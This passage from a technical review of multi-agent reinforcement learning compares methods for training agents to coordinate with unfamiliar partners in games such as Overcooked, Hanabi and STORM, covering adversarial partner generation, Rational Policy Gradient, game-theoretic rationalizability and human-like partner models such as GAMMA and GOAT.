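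Both measures give low scores to a hopeless partner and to one that the ego agent has already mastered. They differ on the second and fourth partners. Regret is highest with the partner whose convention the ego agent has never managed, while learnability stays low for that partner until the ego agent begins to have some success. Learnability is also high for an unreliable partner, even though no teammate could do better with it.

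Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested UPD in Overcooked and in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, where the kitchen changes as well as the partner. They reported that it consistently beat both methods that use populations and methods that don't. In a study with people, UPD agents earned higher returns than all the alternatives, and participants found them more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating. In a 2026 version, Ruhdorfer and colleagues added Level-Based Foraging and described the results a little more cautiously, as consistently strong compared with the same kinds of methods. UPD can also choose the kitchen and the partner together, if a program can generate new kitchens. Wang and colleagues did not include UPD in their comparison.

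UPD's success in Overcooked fits the earlier results from FCP and from Gessler and colleagues, since a partly random partner constantly puts the ego agent in unfamiliar positions. Such a partner is less likely to teach the ego agent a new convention, because all its skill comes from the ego agent. For example, an ego agent that always circles the kitchen clockwise would train mostly with erratic clockwise cooks and would seldom meet a skilled cook who goes counterclockwise.

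## Requiring every test partner to be rational for some teammate

ROTATE discourages sabotage by rewarding partners for competence, so its designer has to find reward weights large enough to make good behaviour worthwhile. Lauffer and colleagues leave the partner's objective unchanged but restrict which policies it can choose. A partner may try to minimise the ego agent's score, but only with a policy that would be optimal for some other teammate. They call this *rationality-preserving policy optimisation* and implement it with an algorithm called *Rational Policy Gradient* (RPG).

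### A best response to somebody

Lauffer and colleagues define *self-sabotage* as behaviour that goes against an agent's own interest in the game because its training objective differs from the game's reward. In a cooperative game both players receive the same reward, so any partner trained only to lower the ego agent's score has an incentive to sabotage itself.

Let O(σ) be the objective that a partner's policy σ is supposed to maximise, such as the negative of the ego agent's return. The constrained problem is

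max over σ of O(σ), where σ must be a best response to at least one policy π′

The policy π′ can be anything the game allows, and it doesn't have to resemble the ego agent's.

In the game where the ego agent plays A or B and its partner plays C, D or E, the constraint excludes E because both C and D earn more than E with any teammate. It allows C, which is a best response to a teammate that plays A, and D, which is a best response to one that plays B. If the ego agent always plays A, the adversary can still play D and give it a score of 0. But the ego agent can now learn to raise its score by playing B more often. In the only equilibrium, the ego agent plays A and B with equal probability, which earns it at least 0.5 with every rational partner.

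The constraint makes no difference in zero-sum games, where a player that minimises its opponent's score is also maximising its own.

A second game from the same paper contains a subtler kind of sabotage:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ego agent plays B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose adversarial diversity has to find two different pairs. The natural choice is A with C and B with E, which gives two self-play returns of 1 and two cross-play returns of 0. Replacing C with D lowers the first pair's self-play return by only 0.1 but lowers one cross-play return by 1, so it increases the objective whenever λ, the weight on cross-play, is above 0.1. Requiring every partner to be rational for some teammate rules out D, because D is worse than C with every teammate.

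Lauffer and colleagues argue that the earlier remedies do not solve this case. ADVERSITY and CoMeDi both make it harder for a partner to tell its own teammate from a stranger, but in a game with one move and nothing to observe, a partner already cannot tell them apart. With ADVERSITY's weight of 0.25 on the repulser, a partner still gains 0.75 × (−0.1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0.175 by switching from C to D. A competence reward helps only if it is large. Against an ego agent that plays B, a partner that maximises regret plus λ times its return with a best response prefers D to C until λ reaches 9.

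### Dominance and rationalizability

The idea behind the constraint comes from game theory and is much older than multi-agent reinforcement learning. An action is *strictly dominated* if another choice, which may be a random mix of actions, does better whatever the other players do. Suppose the first game had an extra action, F, that earned 0.4 with either A or B. C beats F only when the teammate plays A, and D beats it only when the teammate plays B. But an even mix of C and D earns 0.5 on average in both cases, so the mix strictly dominates F.

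The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) states that an action is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any belief about what the other players will do. In a two-player game with a single move, Lauffer and colleagues' constraint therefore removes only the strictly dominated actions.

Larger teams need more care because a player may expect its teammates' choices to be correlated. The encyclopedia describes a three-player game in which one of Charles's actions yields a reward only when Ann and Bob make matching choices. No other choice dominates this action, but it is a best response only if Charles expects Ann's and Bob's choices to be correlated. A designer who tests partners only against teammates that act independently would wrongly reject this action.

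*Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) and *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) independently introduced *rationalizability* to capture how much can be deduced from rationality alone. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to a reasonable belief about the other players, meaning a belief that they are rational, that they expect others to be rational, and so on. In a two-player game, the rationalizable strategies are those that remain after deleting every strictly dominated strategy, then every strategy that is strictly dominated in the smaller game, and so on until there are none left to delete.

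Lauffer and colleagues' constraint stops after the first round, because the hypothetical teammate π′ need not be rational. This can let in a partner that is no more use than E. Suppose each player in a kitchen has two options:

| | Partner cooks | Partner shuts the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent cooks | 10 | 0 |
| Ego agent starts fires | −5 | −2 |

Shutting the kitchen is a best response to a teammate that starts fires, so the constraint allows it. An adversary paired with a good cook will then shut the kitchen every time, so the score is 0 whatever the ego agent does. A second round of deletion solves the problem. Cooking is better than starting fires in both columns, so a rational ego agent never starts fires, and without fires its partner has no reason to shut the kitchen.

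Requiring a partner to be rational for some possible teammate is too permissive here, but requiring rationalizability could be too strict. Rationalizability assumes that a partner expects its teammates to be sensible, and designers of real machines often assume the opposite. Wang and colleagues imagined a robot chef that stops when someone comes too close, a design that makes sense only if some people in the kitchen are careless. An ego agent may well have to work with such a machine.

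### How Rational Policy Gradient works

Searching for rational policies directly would be hard, because the designer would have to compare each candidate with every possible teammate. RPG instead gives each adversarial partner a training companion called a *manipulator*. The partner, which Lauffer and colleagues call a *base agent*, plays with its manipulator in a separate copy of the game and learns only to raise its own return. The manipulator has the adversarial objective but no direct control over the base agent's policy or rewards. It can only act so that the base agent, by learning to work with it, picks up habits that hurt the ego agent.

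In the first game, suppose the manipulator plays A with probability q. The base agent then earns q from C, 1 − q from D and −1 from E. To hurt an ego agent that plays A, the manipulator plays B, so the base agent learns D. It would not learn E for any value of q, since both C and D always earn more.

The manipulator has to anticipate how its behaviour will change what the base agent learns. The general technique is known as *opponent shaping*. Each update has five steps:

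1. Make a temporary copy of every base agent.
2. Let each copy play with its manipulator, and adjust the copy to earn more. Repeat this a fixed number of times. These are the *look-ahead* updates.
3. Let the adjusted copies play the games that count for the adversarial objective, and measure the result.
4. Calculate how a small change in each manipulator's behaviour would have affected that result by changing what the copies learned. Adjust the manipulators in the direction that improves it.
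5. Discard the copies, and give each real base agent one ordinary learning step with its manipulator.

After training, the designer discards the manipulators and keeps the base agents. An ego agent trained only to earn a high return has no incentive to sabotage its partners, so it learns in the usual way, without a manipulator.

Looking further ahead makes learning more stable. In the first game, the two players can cycle indefinitely, with the ego agent moving towards B, its partner switching to C, the ego agent moving back towards A, and so on. With enough look-ahead updates, the manipulator accounts for the ego agent's reply, and play settles on the even mix. In rock-paper-scissors, which also tends to cycle, this took more than eight look-ahead updates.

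A base agent trains with its manipulator but has to perform with other agents, who may lead it into situations it has never seen. A manipulator could exploit this by keeping the base agent's training so narrow that it performs badly with anyone else. To prevent this, *partner-play regularisation* adds some training episodes with the agents that the base agent will later face. These episodes have a small weight, ε, and the base agent tries to earn a high return in them too.

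Lauffer and colleagues built five methods in this way, by adding manipulators to existing adversarial methods:

| Method | Objective of the manipulators |
|---|---|
| AP-RPG | Lower the return of a fixed ego agent |
| AT-RPG | Lower the return of an ego agent that is still learning |
| PAIRED-A-RPG | Raise the regret of a fixed ego agent |
| PAIRED-RPG | Raise the regret of an ego agent that is still learning |
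| AD-RPG | Raise self-play returns and lower cross-play returns within a population |

In these experiments, adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play, and AD-RPG took about three times as long as adversarial diversity. The estimates in step 4 are also noisy, so training needs large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the base agents end up with rational policies. Each agent learns towards a best response but may not have reached one when training stops.

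### Results in Overcooked and Hanabi

Cramped Room, the small kitchen with few good strategies, gives the clearest comparison. Each method trained a population to score well in self-play and badly in cross-play.

| Method | Self-play return | Cross-play return |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

Videos of the games show that agents trained with the first two methods, when paired with a stranger, stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve any soup. Their cross-play scores therefore reflect sabotage rather than completely incompatible ways of cooking, as the numbers alone would suggest. A cross-play return of 1.25 is one soup in every 16 games. CoMeDi's mixed-play, which had worked in Balance Beam, failed to prevent the sabotage here.

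Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room has very little real diversity to find, and Gessler and colleagues' nearly equal self-play and cross-play averages for this kitchen support that conclusion. But another of Lauffer and colleagues' experiments complicates it. They took a self-play agent that scored 240 in Cramped Room, used AP-RPG to search for a rational partner that would do badly with it, and found one that brought the score down to 4.6. (Their project website gives the score as zero.) The self-play agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, and the adversary went counterclockwise.

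An adversary that didn't have to be rational for some teammate blocked the plate dispenser. This would ruin any agent's score, so it gives no information about the ego agent. The counterclockwise cook also ruins the score, but by exposing a specific weakness that more training could fix.

It also shows that Cramped Room has at least two conventions, even if self-play usually settles on the same one. The AD-RPG population's perfect cross-play score may therefore be partly due to flexibility. Partner-play rewards members of a population for working well together, and agents that train together can learn to give way to each other.

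In a broader test, Lauffer and colleagues paired agents from five training runs each of adversarial diversity, AD-RPG and two kinds of self-play. The two kinds of self-play differed only in how strongly training encouraged random actions. Every pairing played 1,000 games. In Forced Coordination, where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, self-play agents usually worked well with agents of the same kind but could not work with the other kind at all. AD-RPG agents did almost perfectly with every type of partner when they were the cook who receives the onions, but were less adaptable in the other role.

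In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, which allow more strategies, self-play agents from different runs scored very poorly together, and AD-RPG agents did much better. AD-RPG's advantage was smaller in simplified versions of Hanabi with three or four colours, where self-play with strong randomness also did well. The test partners all came from the same few training methods, and none were people, so an agent that did well here might not work with a wider range of partners.

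### Attacks that tell agents apart

The other main test was STORM, a game in which two agents walk round a grid collecting red and green coins. When they meet, they can choose to interact. The game then picks one coin from each agent's collection, and both agents earn a point if the colours match.

AD-RPG produced one pair that collected red coins and another that collected green. When agents from different pairs played together, each began by collecting its usual colour. Once they noticed the mismatch, they picked up a matching coin, which gave them part of the reward. CoMeDi's agents did not try to match, and their cross-play return fell to zero. In a variant with a small penalty whenever either agent stood in the top-left corner, CoMeDi's agents deliberately incurred large penalties with unfamiliar partners, while AD-RPG's agents stayed out of the corner.

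Lauffer and colleagues then hid each agent's position from the other, so neither could react to the other's movements. They trained ego agents with seven methods, froze them, and attacked each one in three ways.

| How the ego agent trained | Return in training | Unconstrained attack | Rational attack on return (AP-RPG) | Rational attack on regret (PAIRED-A-RPG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
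| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unconstrained attacker collected no coins, so every ego agent scored zero, and a good agent looked no better than one that had learned nothing. Under the rational attacks, however, PAIRED-RPG scored at least 0.84, while self-play fell to 0.16 with a partner that another agent could have worked with.

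The two rational attacks give conflicting results for self-play and AD-RPG, which exposes a weakness in the method. AP-RPG is supposed to find the rational partner with whom the ego agent scores lowest. If it always succeeded, no agent would score higher under AP-RPG than under the regret attack, which searches the same set of partners with a different objective. Four of the seven agents did. For example, the self-play agent scored 0.96 under AP-RPG, even though another rational partner would have reduced its score to 0.16. A high score under attack may just mean that the attacker didn't search well enough, so it makes sense to try more than one kind of attack.

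AD-RPG's score of 0.25 also gives reason for caution about its results in Overcooked. When its agents could not see their partner, they were barely more robust than self-play agents, so much of their success elsewhere probably comes from watching the other player and adjusting.

### Saboteurs that still pass

These results show that the algorithm usually avoids sabotage. The definition behind it is much weaker than it looks, for two reasons.

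One problem is that, because of ties, the constraint taken literally excludes no test partner in STORM or Forced Coordination. In STORM, a teammate that never collects a coin earns nothing with any partner, so every policy is a best response to it. That includes never collecting a coin, which is how the unconstrained attacker behaved. In Forced Coordination, every policy is also a best response to a teammate that never moves.

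RPG avoids this problem in practice because the manipulator influences the base agent only through what the base agent learns. If the manipulator stands still, the base agent gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from and the manipulator can't steer it towards sabotage.

The second reason is that a best response only has to be good in situations that actually arise. The partner that blocks the kitchen unless its teammate opens with a secret move earns the highest possible return with a teammate that always makes that move. Its behavior after other moves doesn't affect that return, so the partner is a best response to that teammate.

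Game theorists have long faced the same gap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter standard, *substantive rationality*, which requires a player's choice to be rational at every point where it might have to move, including points that its own plan would never reach. Even this standard might not exclude the secret-move partner. After a wrong first move, that partner could decide that its teammate will do nothing useful, in which case blocking would not reduce the reward it expects.

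A better remedy is to require caution. Pearce proposed a stronger form of rationalizability for players who are "cautious" as well as rational. A cautious player can be defined as one who gives every strategy of the others some probability. A strategy is a best response to such a belief exactly when it isn't *weakly dominated*, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some. Asheim and Dufwenberg point out that a rationalizable strategy can still be weakly dominated, and the strategies of both saboteurs are. A partner that keeps cooking after a missed signal does at least as well as the blocker with every teammate and better with some. A partner that collects coins does at least as well as one that doesn't.

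Requiring caution still allows the partner that shuts the kitchen, because that partner can believe fires are very likely without being certain. A minimum competence requirement, like the one in ROTATE, would exclude that partner but not the one with the secret move. The table compares the tests on these partners and a fourth type, discussed below.

| Partner | Best response to some teammate | Rationalizable | Best response to a cautious belief | Competent with its best teammate |
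|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never collects a coin in STORM | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cooks after a secret move, otherwise blocks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always shuts the kitchen in case of fire | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Follows a convention worth 0.9 when a safe action always earns 1 | No | No | No | Yes |

Combining caution with competence would exclude all three saboteurs. RPG doesn't enforce either directly, but partner-play has a similar effect to caution. Suppose the secret-move partner also trains with a stranger who makes the wrong first move, and would earn 0 by blocking and 4 by carrying on. With a partner-play weight ε of 0.1, carrying on is worth an extra 0.4 to the base agent. Its episodes with the manipulator always begin with the secret move, so they give it no reason to block, and even a small weight on partner-play removes the incentive to sabotage.

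This only works for strangers that the base agent trains with. A held-out ego agent may create situations that neither the manipulator nor the training partners did, and the base agent's behaviour in those situations is again unconstrained. Choosing the weight also means compromising between diversity and robustness. For AD-RPG, Lauffer and colleagues found that values between 0.05 and 0.1 were better for producing diverse partners, and values between 0.1 and 0.2 were better for producing robust ones. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses all influence over the base agent.

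The experiments suggest that partner-play narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The STORM agents that switched colours behaved sensibly in a situation their own pair would never have created. The counterclockwise cook did less well. Going counterclockwise is reasonable, but when it met the ego agent head-on, it kept waiting for the other cook to move. It would rarely meet a manipulator that circles the same way head-on, so the search for a best response does little to discourage this waiting. Partner-play gave the adversary some reason to step aside, but the pair still served less than one soup in four games.

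A designer could reasonably call this a fair test of the ego agent, since either cook could have given way. But if the partner's refusal to move caused most of the lost score, the ego agent would do better with an ordinary counterclockwise cook than the 4.6 suggests.

### Ordinary partners that fail

The definition can also be too strict. Lauffer and colleagues describe a game in which one of the partner's actions earns 1 with any teammate, while two others earn 0.9 if the teammate makes the matching choice and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint allows only the action that always earns 1, so an ego agent trained under it would never need to learn to match a partner that plays one of the other two. Yet a partner could easily have learned one of those conventions in its old team, where it lost only a tenth of the score and had no reason to look for something better.

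Most real partners are imperfect in ways like this. A beginner who sometimes drops a plate isn't a best response to anyone, except through the kind of tie described above, because dropping fewer plates would help with almost every teammate. Old software that takes a slightly inefficient route isn't a best response either. A strict rationality test would also exclude the partly trained partners that made FCP effective. It is probably better to use rational adversaries to look for clashes of convention and to add unskilled partners separately.

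A rational partner can still be uncooperative when the players' interests differ. Lauffer and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the game of chicken, in which each player can yield or press on. If both press on, each loses 10 points. If only one does, it gains a point and the other loses one. Pressing on is a best response to a teammate that yields, so the constrained adversary always presses on, just as the unconstrained one does, and the ego agent learns to always yield.

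Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, limit the adversary in a different way, which leaves room for mistakes. The ego agent starts from some expectation of how its partner will play. It then prepares for an imaginary partner that departs from this expectation in order to hurt it, but pays a price for doing so. The ego agent's objective is

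min over p of [ V(π, p) + KL(p, σ) / τ ]

where σ is the partner's expected behaviour, p is the imaginary partner's behaviour, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ is the ego agent's aversion to risk. Qu and colleagues also add a bonus for randomness to each player's objective, which means that players usually choose the better action but sometimes choose a worse one. They cite evidence that this describes how people play in simple experiments better than classical equilibrium does.

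This rule allows harmful actions but penalizes them more the less the ego agent expects them. In the game with C, D and E, suppose the ego agent plays its even mix. If it expects E never to happen, the imaginary partner can't play E, because the divergence would be infinite. If it expects E 1% of the time, the imaginary partner plays E about 4% of the time when τ is 1 and about 95% of the time when τ is 5, so setting τ too high means training with a saboteur again.

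Moderate risk aversion can improve teamwork as well as robustness. Qu and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing an object towards a target, where each is penalized for its own effort. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed, so the object falls short by a third. As each robot becomes more averse to the risk that the other will slack off, it pushes harder, and up to a point both are better off. In experiments on several cooperative tasks, including one with language models, agents trained with risk aversion worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with a standard method. The standard agents often learned to leave the hard work to their training partner, which fails when a new partner has learned to do the same.

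## Limiting partners to behaviour people might show

A strict rationality test would exclude a beginner who drops plates, although an agent that cooks with people will meet many beginners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses examples of behaviour instead of a definition. Its method, Generative Online Adversarial Training (GOAT), trains a model to reproduce the play of cooperative agents and then freezes it. An adversary looks for difficult partners only among those the frozen model can produce.

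### Imitating people from a few recorded games

The simplest human-like partner comes from *behaviour cloning*, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) treats as a classification problem. The model receives the state of the game and outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of the action a person took in that state. Researchers call the model a *human proxy* when it stands in for people in a test.

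Recorded human play is scarce, and researchers still use Carroll and colleagues' recordings from 2019. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* divides them into 9 to 14 games per kitchen for training and 3 to 5 for a separate test proxy. Cleaning the data can also make it less representative. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* recorded games in four new kitchens and discarded those where the players seemed disengaged. This left about 30 games per kitchen, and a clone of the players in them can't prepare an agent for a distracted partner.

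*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by clones and by people in three kitchens and found that the clones reproduced only part of what people did. The clones trained for *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) stood in one place most of the time. The suspected cause is that the game ran too fast for people to react during recording and that the clones copied their inactivity.

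Such gaps matter because trained agents can fail in ordinary situations. Gessler and colleagues tried several of Carroll and colleagues' agents in Cramped Room. When the human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion, although they could do every step of making soup.

### GAMMA, a model that generates partners

GOAT builds on a method called GAMMA, which Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, developed to imitate many different players with one model. The model is a *variational autoencoder*, which has two parts. The encoder reads a recorded game and summarises the player's style as a code, z, made up of 16 numbers. The decoder receives this code and the player's history so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

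average over recorded games of [ Σ log p(action | z, history) ] − β × KL(q(z | game), N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the encoder's codes, q, close to a standard normal distribution, so a code drawn at random from that distribution should also produce a plausible player. The weight β balances the two.

The code is useful when players have different habits. If half the recorded cooks circle clockwise and half counterclockwise, a simple clone that receives only the current state may choose a new direction at every step and move back and forth. A decoder with a fixed code can keep circling clockwise for a whole game.

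GAMMA trains an ego agent in four steps:

1. Record games between members of a population of trained agents. Liang and colleagues recorded 100,000 per kitchen.
2. Train the encoder and decoder on these games.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a random code and let the decoder play as the partner with that code.
4. Train the ego agent by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible with these partners.

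A code between those of two known players can produce a partner unlike either, so the ego agent plays with more partners than the original population contained. Liang and colleagues expect human behaviour to fall within this wider range more often.

*Human-adaptive sampling* can also steer the model towards human behaviour. It encodes a small number of human games, averages the codes, and draws new codes from a normal distribution around that average. It also adjusts the model using those human games.

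Eighty people tested nine agents by playing one-minute games with them in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. One source of partners was a *maximum entropy population* (MEP), whose members earn a bonus in training for varied behaviour across the population. The table shows average scores with and without GAMMA's generated partners.

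| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, without GAMMA | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Multi-Strategy Counter, without GAMMA | Multi-Strategy Counter, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP and human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

GAMMA raised the average in seven of eight comparisons, although the gain for MEP in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. Combining MEP with human games gave the highest score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that this combination beat the strongest alternatives by 60% and 43%, but by the averages in the table it beat the best agent trained without GAMMA by only 20% and 9%, and the 9% lead was not significant.

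Human data helped most where there were more ways to play. In the Multi-Strategy Counter kitchen, a clone of the players in a few dozen recorded games was a better training partner than any of the three artificial populations. But a dataset this small is easy to overfit. In an early version of the experiment, adjusting only the decoder on human games gave a score of 104 in this kitchen, while adjusting the whole model gave 34. Later, keeping the model closer to its original form fixed most of the problem.

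The low CoMeDi scores in Multi-Strategy Counter show the effect of training on examples that omit something people do. If one cook is making onion soup and the other tomato soup, they can reach a state from which the game can't recover. CoMeDi was meant to exclude sabotage, but its objective also discourages conventions that clash in this way, so its population contained no tomato strategies. In what Liang and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out", a GAMMA model trained on that population learned none either.

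### GOAT, a search for the ego agent's weaknesses

GAMMA draws codes at random, so the ego agent may spend much of its practice with partners it already handles well. GOAT adds an adversary to pick the codes. This small neural network turns a random code into a new one at the start of an episode. It doesn't choose the partner's actions, and it can't change the decoder. A penalty and fixed limits discourage it from choosing extreme codes that the decoder wasn't trained on.

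Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary chooses a code, and the decoder uses it to act as a partner.
2. Two copies of this partner play together.
3. The partner plays with the ego agent.
4. The adversary learns to increase the return from step 2 minus the return from step 3. The ego agent learns to increase the return from step 3.

The difference in step 4 is a proxy for regret. ROTATE trains a best response for each partner, whereas GOAT avoids this training by assuming that each partner works well with a copy of itself. That assumption fails for a cook who does only one job. The returns in this table are invented.

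| Partner | Return with own copy | Return with ego agent | Return with best response | GOAT's estimate of regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 10 | 40 | −10 | 30 |
| Does every job, in an unfamiliar way | 100 | 30 | 110 | 70 | 80 |
| Fills pots but never serves | 0 | 20 | 100 | −20 | 80 |

GOAT's estimate correctly ranks the second partner above the first. But two cooks who only fill pots serve no soup, so the adversary has no incentive to choose the third partner, even though the ego agent could learn as much from it as from the second.

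Sabotage is less likely than in earlier adversarial methods because the adversary only selects partners and never trains them. The decoder learned from agents that were trying to score, and the adversary's objective cannot train it to use a handshake.

Chaudhary and colleagues' claim that the decoder can't produce sabotage at all is too strong. In one of their experiments, the adversary's only objective was to minimise the ego agent's return, and it kept choosing partners with low returns, including one that stood still in a corner. Freezing the model therefore doesn't guarantee a useful partner, and GOAT also needs the regret objective to avoid hopeless ones. If the original population had contained saboteurs, the decoder would have learned to imitate them too. As with any fixed population, the adversary can't find a weakness that no available partner exposes.

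### GOAT's results with a proxy and with people

Chaudhary and colleagues trained the decoder on an MEP population and compared GOAT with five other methods in the same two kitchens. With a human proxy as partner, GOAT learned faster than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and GAMMA, and finished with a higher score in both kitchens. It also beat the version that minimised the ego agent's return.

Forty people then played six rounds each, one with each agent. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT's score was 38% higher than that of the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's score was not significantly different from GAMMA's or MEP's, although GOAT had outscored both with the proxy there too. Chaudhary and colleagues think all three methods were close to the best possible score in that kitchen.

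That explanation is doubtful, because in Liang and colleagues' study, using human games raised GAMMA's score in Counter Circuit from 81 to 91. GOAT was compared with the version of GAMMA without human games, so this experiment doesn't show that searching for weaknesses works better than collecting a few recordings of people. The statistics also need caution, because one reported p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which 40 people playing one round with each agent could hardly produce. The test probably treated many related measurements from the same game as independent.

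Generated partners don't help everywhere. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) introduced TALENTS, which also learns a model of partners but lets the ego agent estimate its partner's strategy and adapt during the game. TALENTS beat GAMMA in most kitchens, but in Forced Coordination an agent trained directly with the original population beat both. This may be because each cook in that kitchen has a fixed job and practising with a wide range of poor partners distracts the agent.

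### Partners with human reflexes

Another way to get plausible partners is to give them human limitations and let them play as well as they can. Simmons, De Ath and Everson did this in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (October 2026), using Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The ego agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

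The partners' limits come from research on human perception and movement:

- A partner sees the game with an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds, and its key presses take effect after another 60 to 80.
- After pressing a key, it has to wait 120 to 150 milliseconds on average before it can act again.
- It doesn't notice a change in speed or tilt until the change exceeds a threshold, which is mostly proportional to the speed or tilt itself.

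Simmons and colleagues gave each of 45 training partners its own delays and thresholds, then trained it to fly the whole craft alone for the ordinary reward. Because these partners never trained with a teammate, they had no opportunity to develop a handshake and no incentive to sabotage anyone.

Simmons and colleagues compared how 20 people, agents with the limits and agents without them played the game alone, using 22 features such as how long they held each key. On a scale where zero means identical behaviour, the distance from the human players was 4.12 for agents with the limits and 7.41 for agents without them. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average. The limits therefore make agents more human-like, but the agents still don't play like people. Agents with the limits also varied less than people did in how long they fired the main engine.

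The next table compares ego agents by the partners they trained with. Population-based training (PBT) here means that 46 agents trained with one another. All the test partners were new, with one minor exception.

| Training partners | Return with partners of the same kind | Return with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with human limits | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| PBT agents | 277.9 | 242.9 |
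| FCP agents | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One partner that learned alongside the ego agent | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The first ego agent, which trained with partners that had human limits, was the only one that did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind it knew. But partners with human limits were the hardest for every ego agent, so its score with familiar kinds was the lowest to begin with. With test partners from families that neither agent in a comparison had trained with, it was statistically indistinguishable from the PBT and FCP agents. With new partners that had human limits, it beat the FCP agent by 21 points but was not clearly better than the PBT agent. A study with 100 people is still to come, so there is no evidence yet that training with these partners prepares an agent better for real people.

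Delays and thresholds also leave out habits of thought, such as a mistaken idea of how to play. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) models people as imperfect in consistent ways and updates its predictions based on a particular person's actions. It predicted human moves in Overcooked almost as well as a clone did, while self-play agents predicted them no better than chance.

### Partners that start as written descriptions

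*PopGen*, also from October 2026, uses language models to come up with different ways of playing:

1. Gemini 3 Flash reads a description of the game and proposes more kinds of player than are needed, such as a cook who concentrates on putting onions in the pot. It then selects the best ones.
2. It writes a program that plays in each of the selected ways.
3. The program plays several games with a simple partner, and a model that can read images judges whether the play matches the description.
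4. If too few games match, Gemini 3 Pro suggests corrections and the first model rewrites the program. This repeats until the program passes or the attempts run out.

The team measures a population's diversity by how much its descriptions differ in meaning, calculated from a language model's numerical representations of the text. Two cooks who carry onions by different routes share one description, so the method avoids much superficial variety. But descriptions that differ in meaning can still call for the same response from a teammate. The programs also matched their descriptions in only about two thirds of the games.

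The team trained ego agents with these programs and tested the agents with four scripted partners in each of four games. The table compares the results with the best result among four rival methods. In the game Rendezvous, players try to meet at one of four landmarks.

| Game | Average with PopGen | Best rival's average | Worst partner with PopGen | Best rival's worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
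| Rendezvous | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Predator-prey | 1.59 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| Overcooked | 120.9 | 86.3 | 31.2 | 11.2 |

PopGen led in every column, but several margins were small compared with the variation between runs. In Overcooked, PopGen's worst-partner score had a standard deviation of 44.6, which was larger than the score itself.

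The Overcooked average also depends heavily on one partner, a cook who fills the pot and starts it but never serves. PopGen's agents scored 341 with this cook and 36, 53 and 53 with the other three. CoMeDi's scored 81 with this cook and 11, 141 and 112 with the others, so without this cook CoMeDi would lead with an average of 88 to PopGen's 47. Two of the rival populations, Self-Play and FCP, were also unusually weak. The self-play agents they were built from almost never served a soup, even when paired with copies of themselves, so ego agents that trained with them had little chance to learn from a capable cook.

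No people took part in the tests. The claim that PopGen's partners are realistic depends on a language model's judgements of whether a real player might plausibly behave in each of the ways described.

### A comparison by 66 people

In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (October 2026) tested GAMMA and GOAT with people in a burrito-making game and compared them with their own method, PIP. Each player sees only a 7-by-7 area around itself, so partners often disappear from view. Yang and colleagues adapted GAMMA and GOAT to this restriction.

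PIP changes both the partners and the ego agent:

- *A new partner generator.* One autoencoder learns from everything that either player can see. A second autoencoder sees only one player's view, but learns to produce similar codes. This helps it distinguish between styles of play that look alike from one side.
- *Predictions about the partner.* The ego agent learns to estimate where its partner is and what it will do next, and uses these estimates when choosing its own actions.

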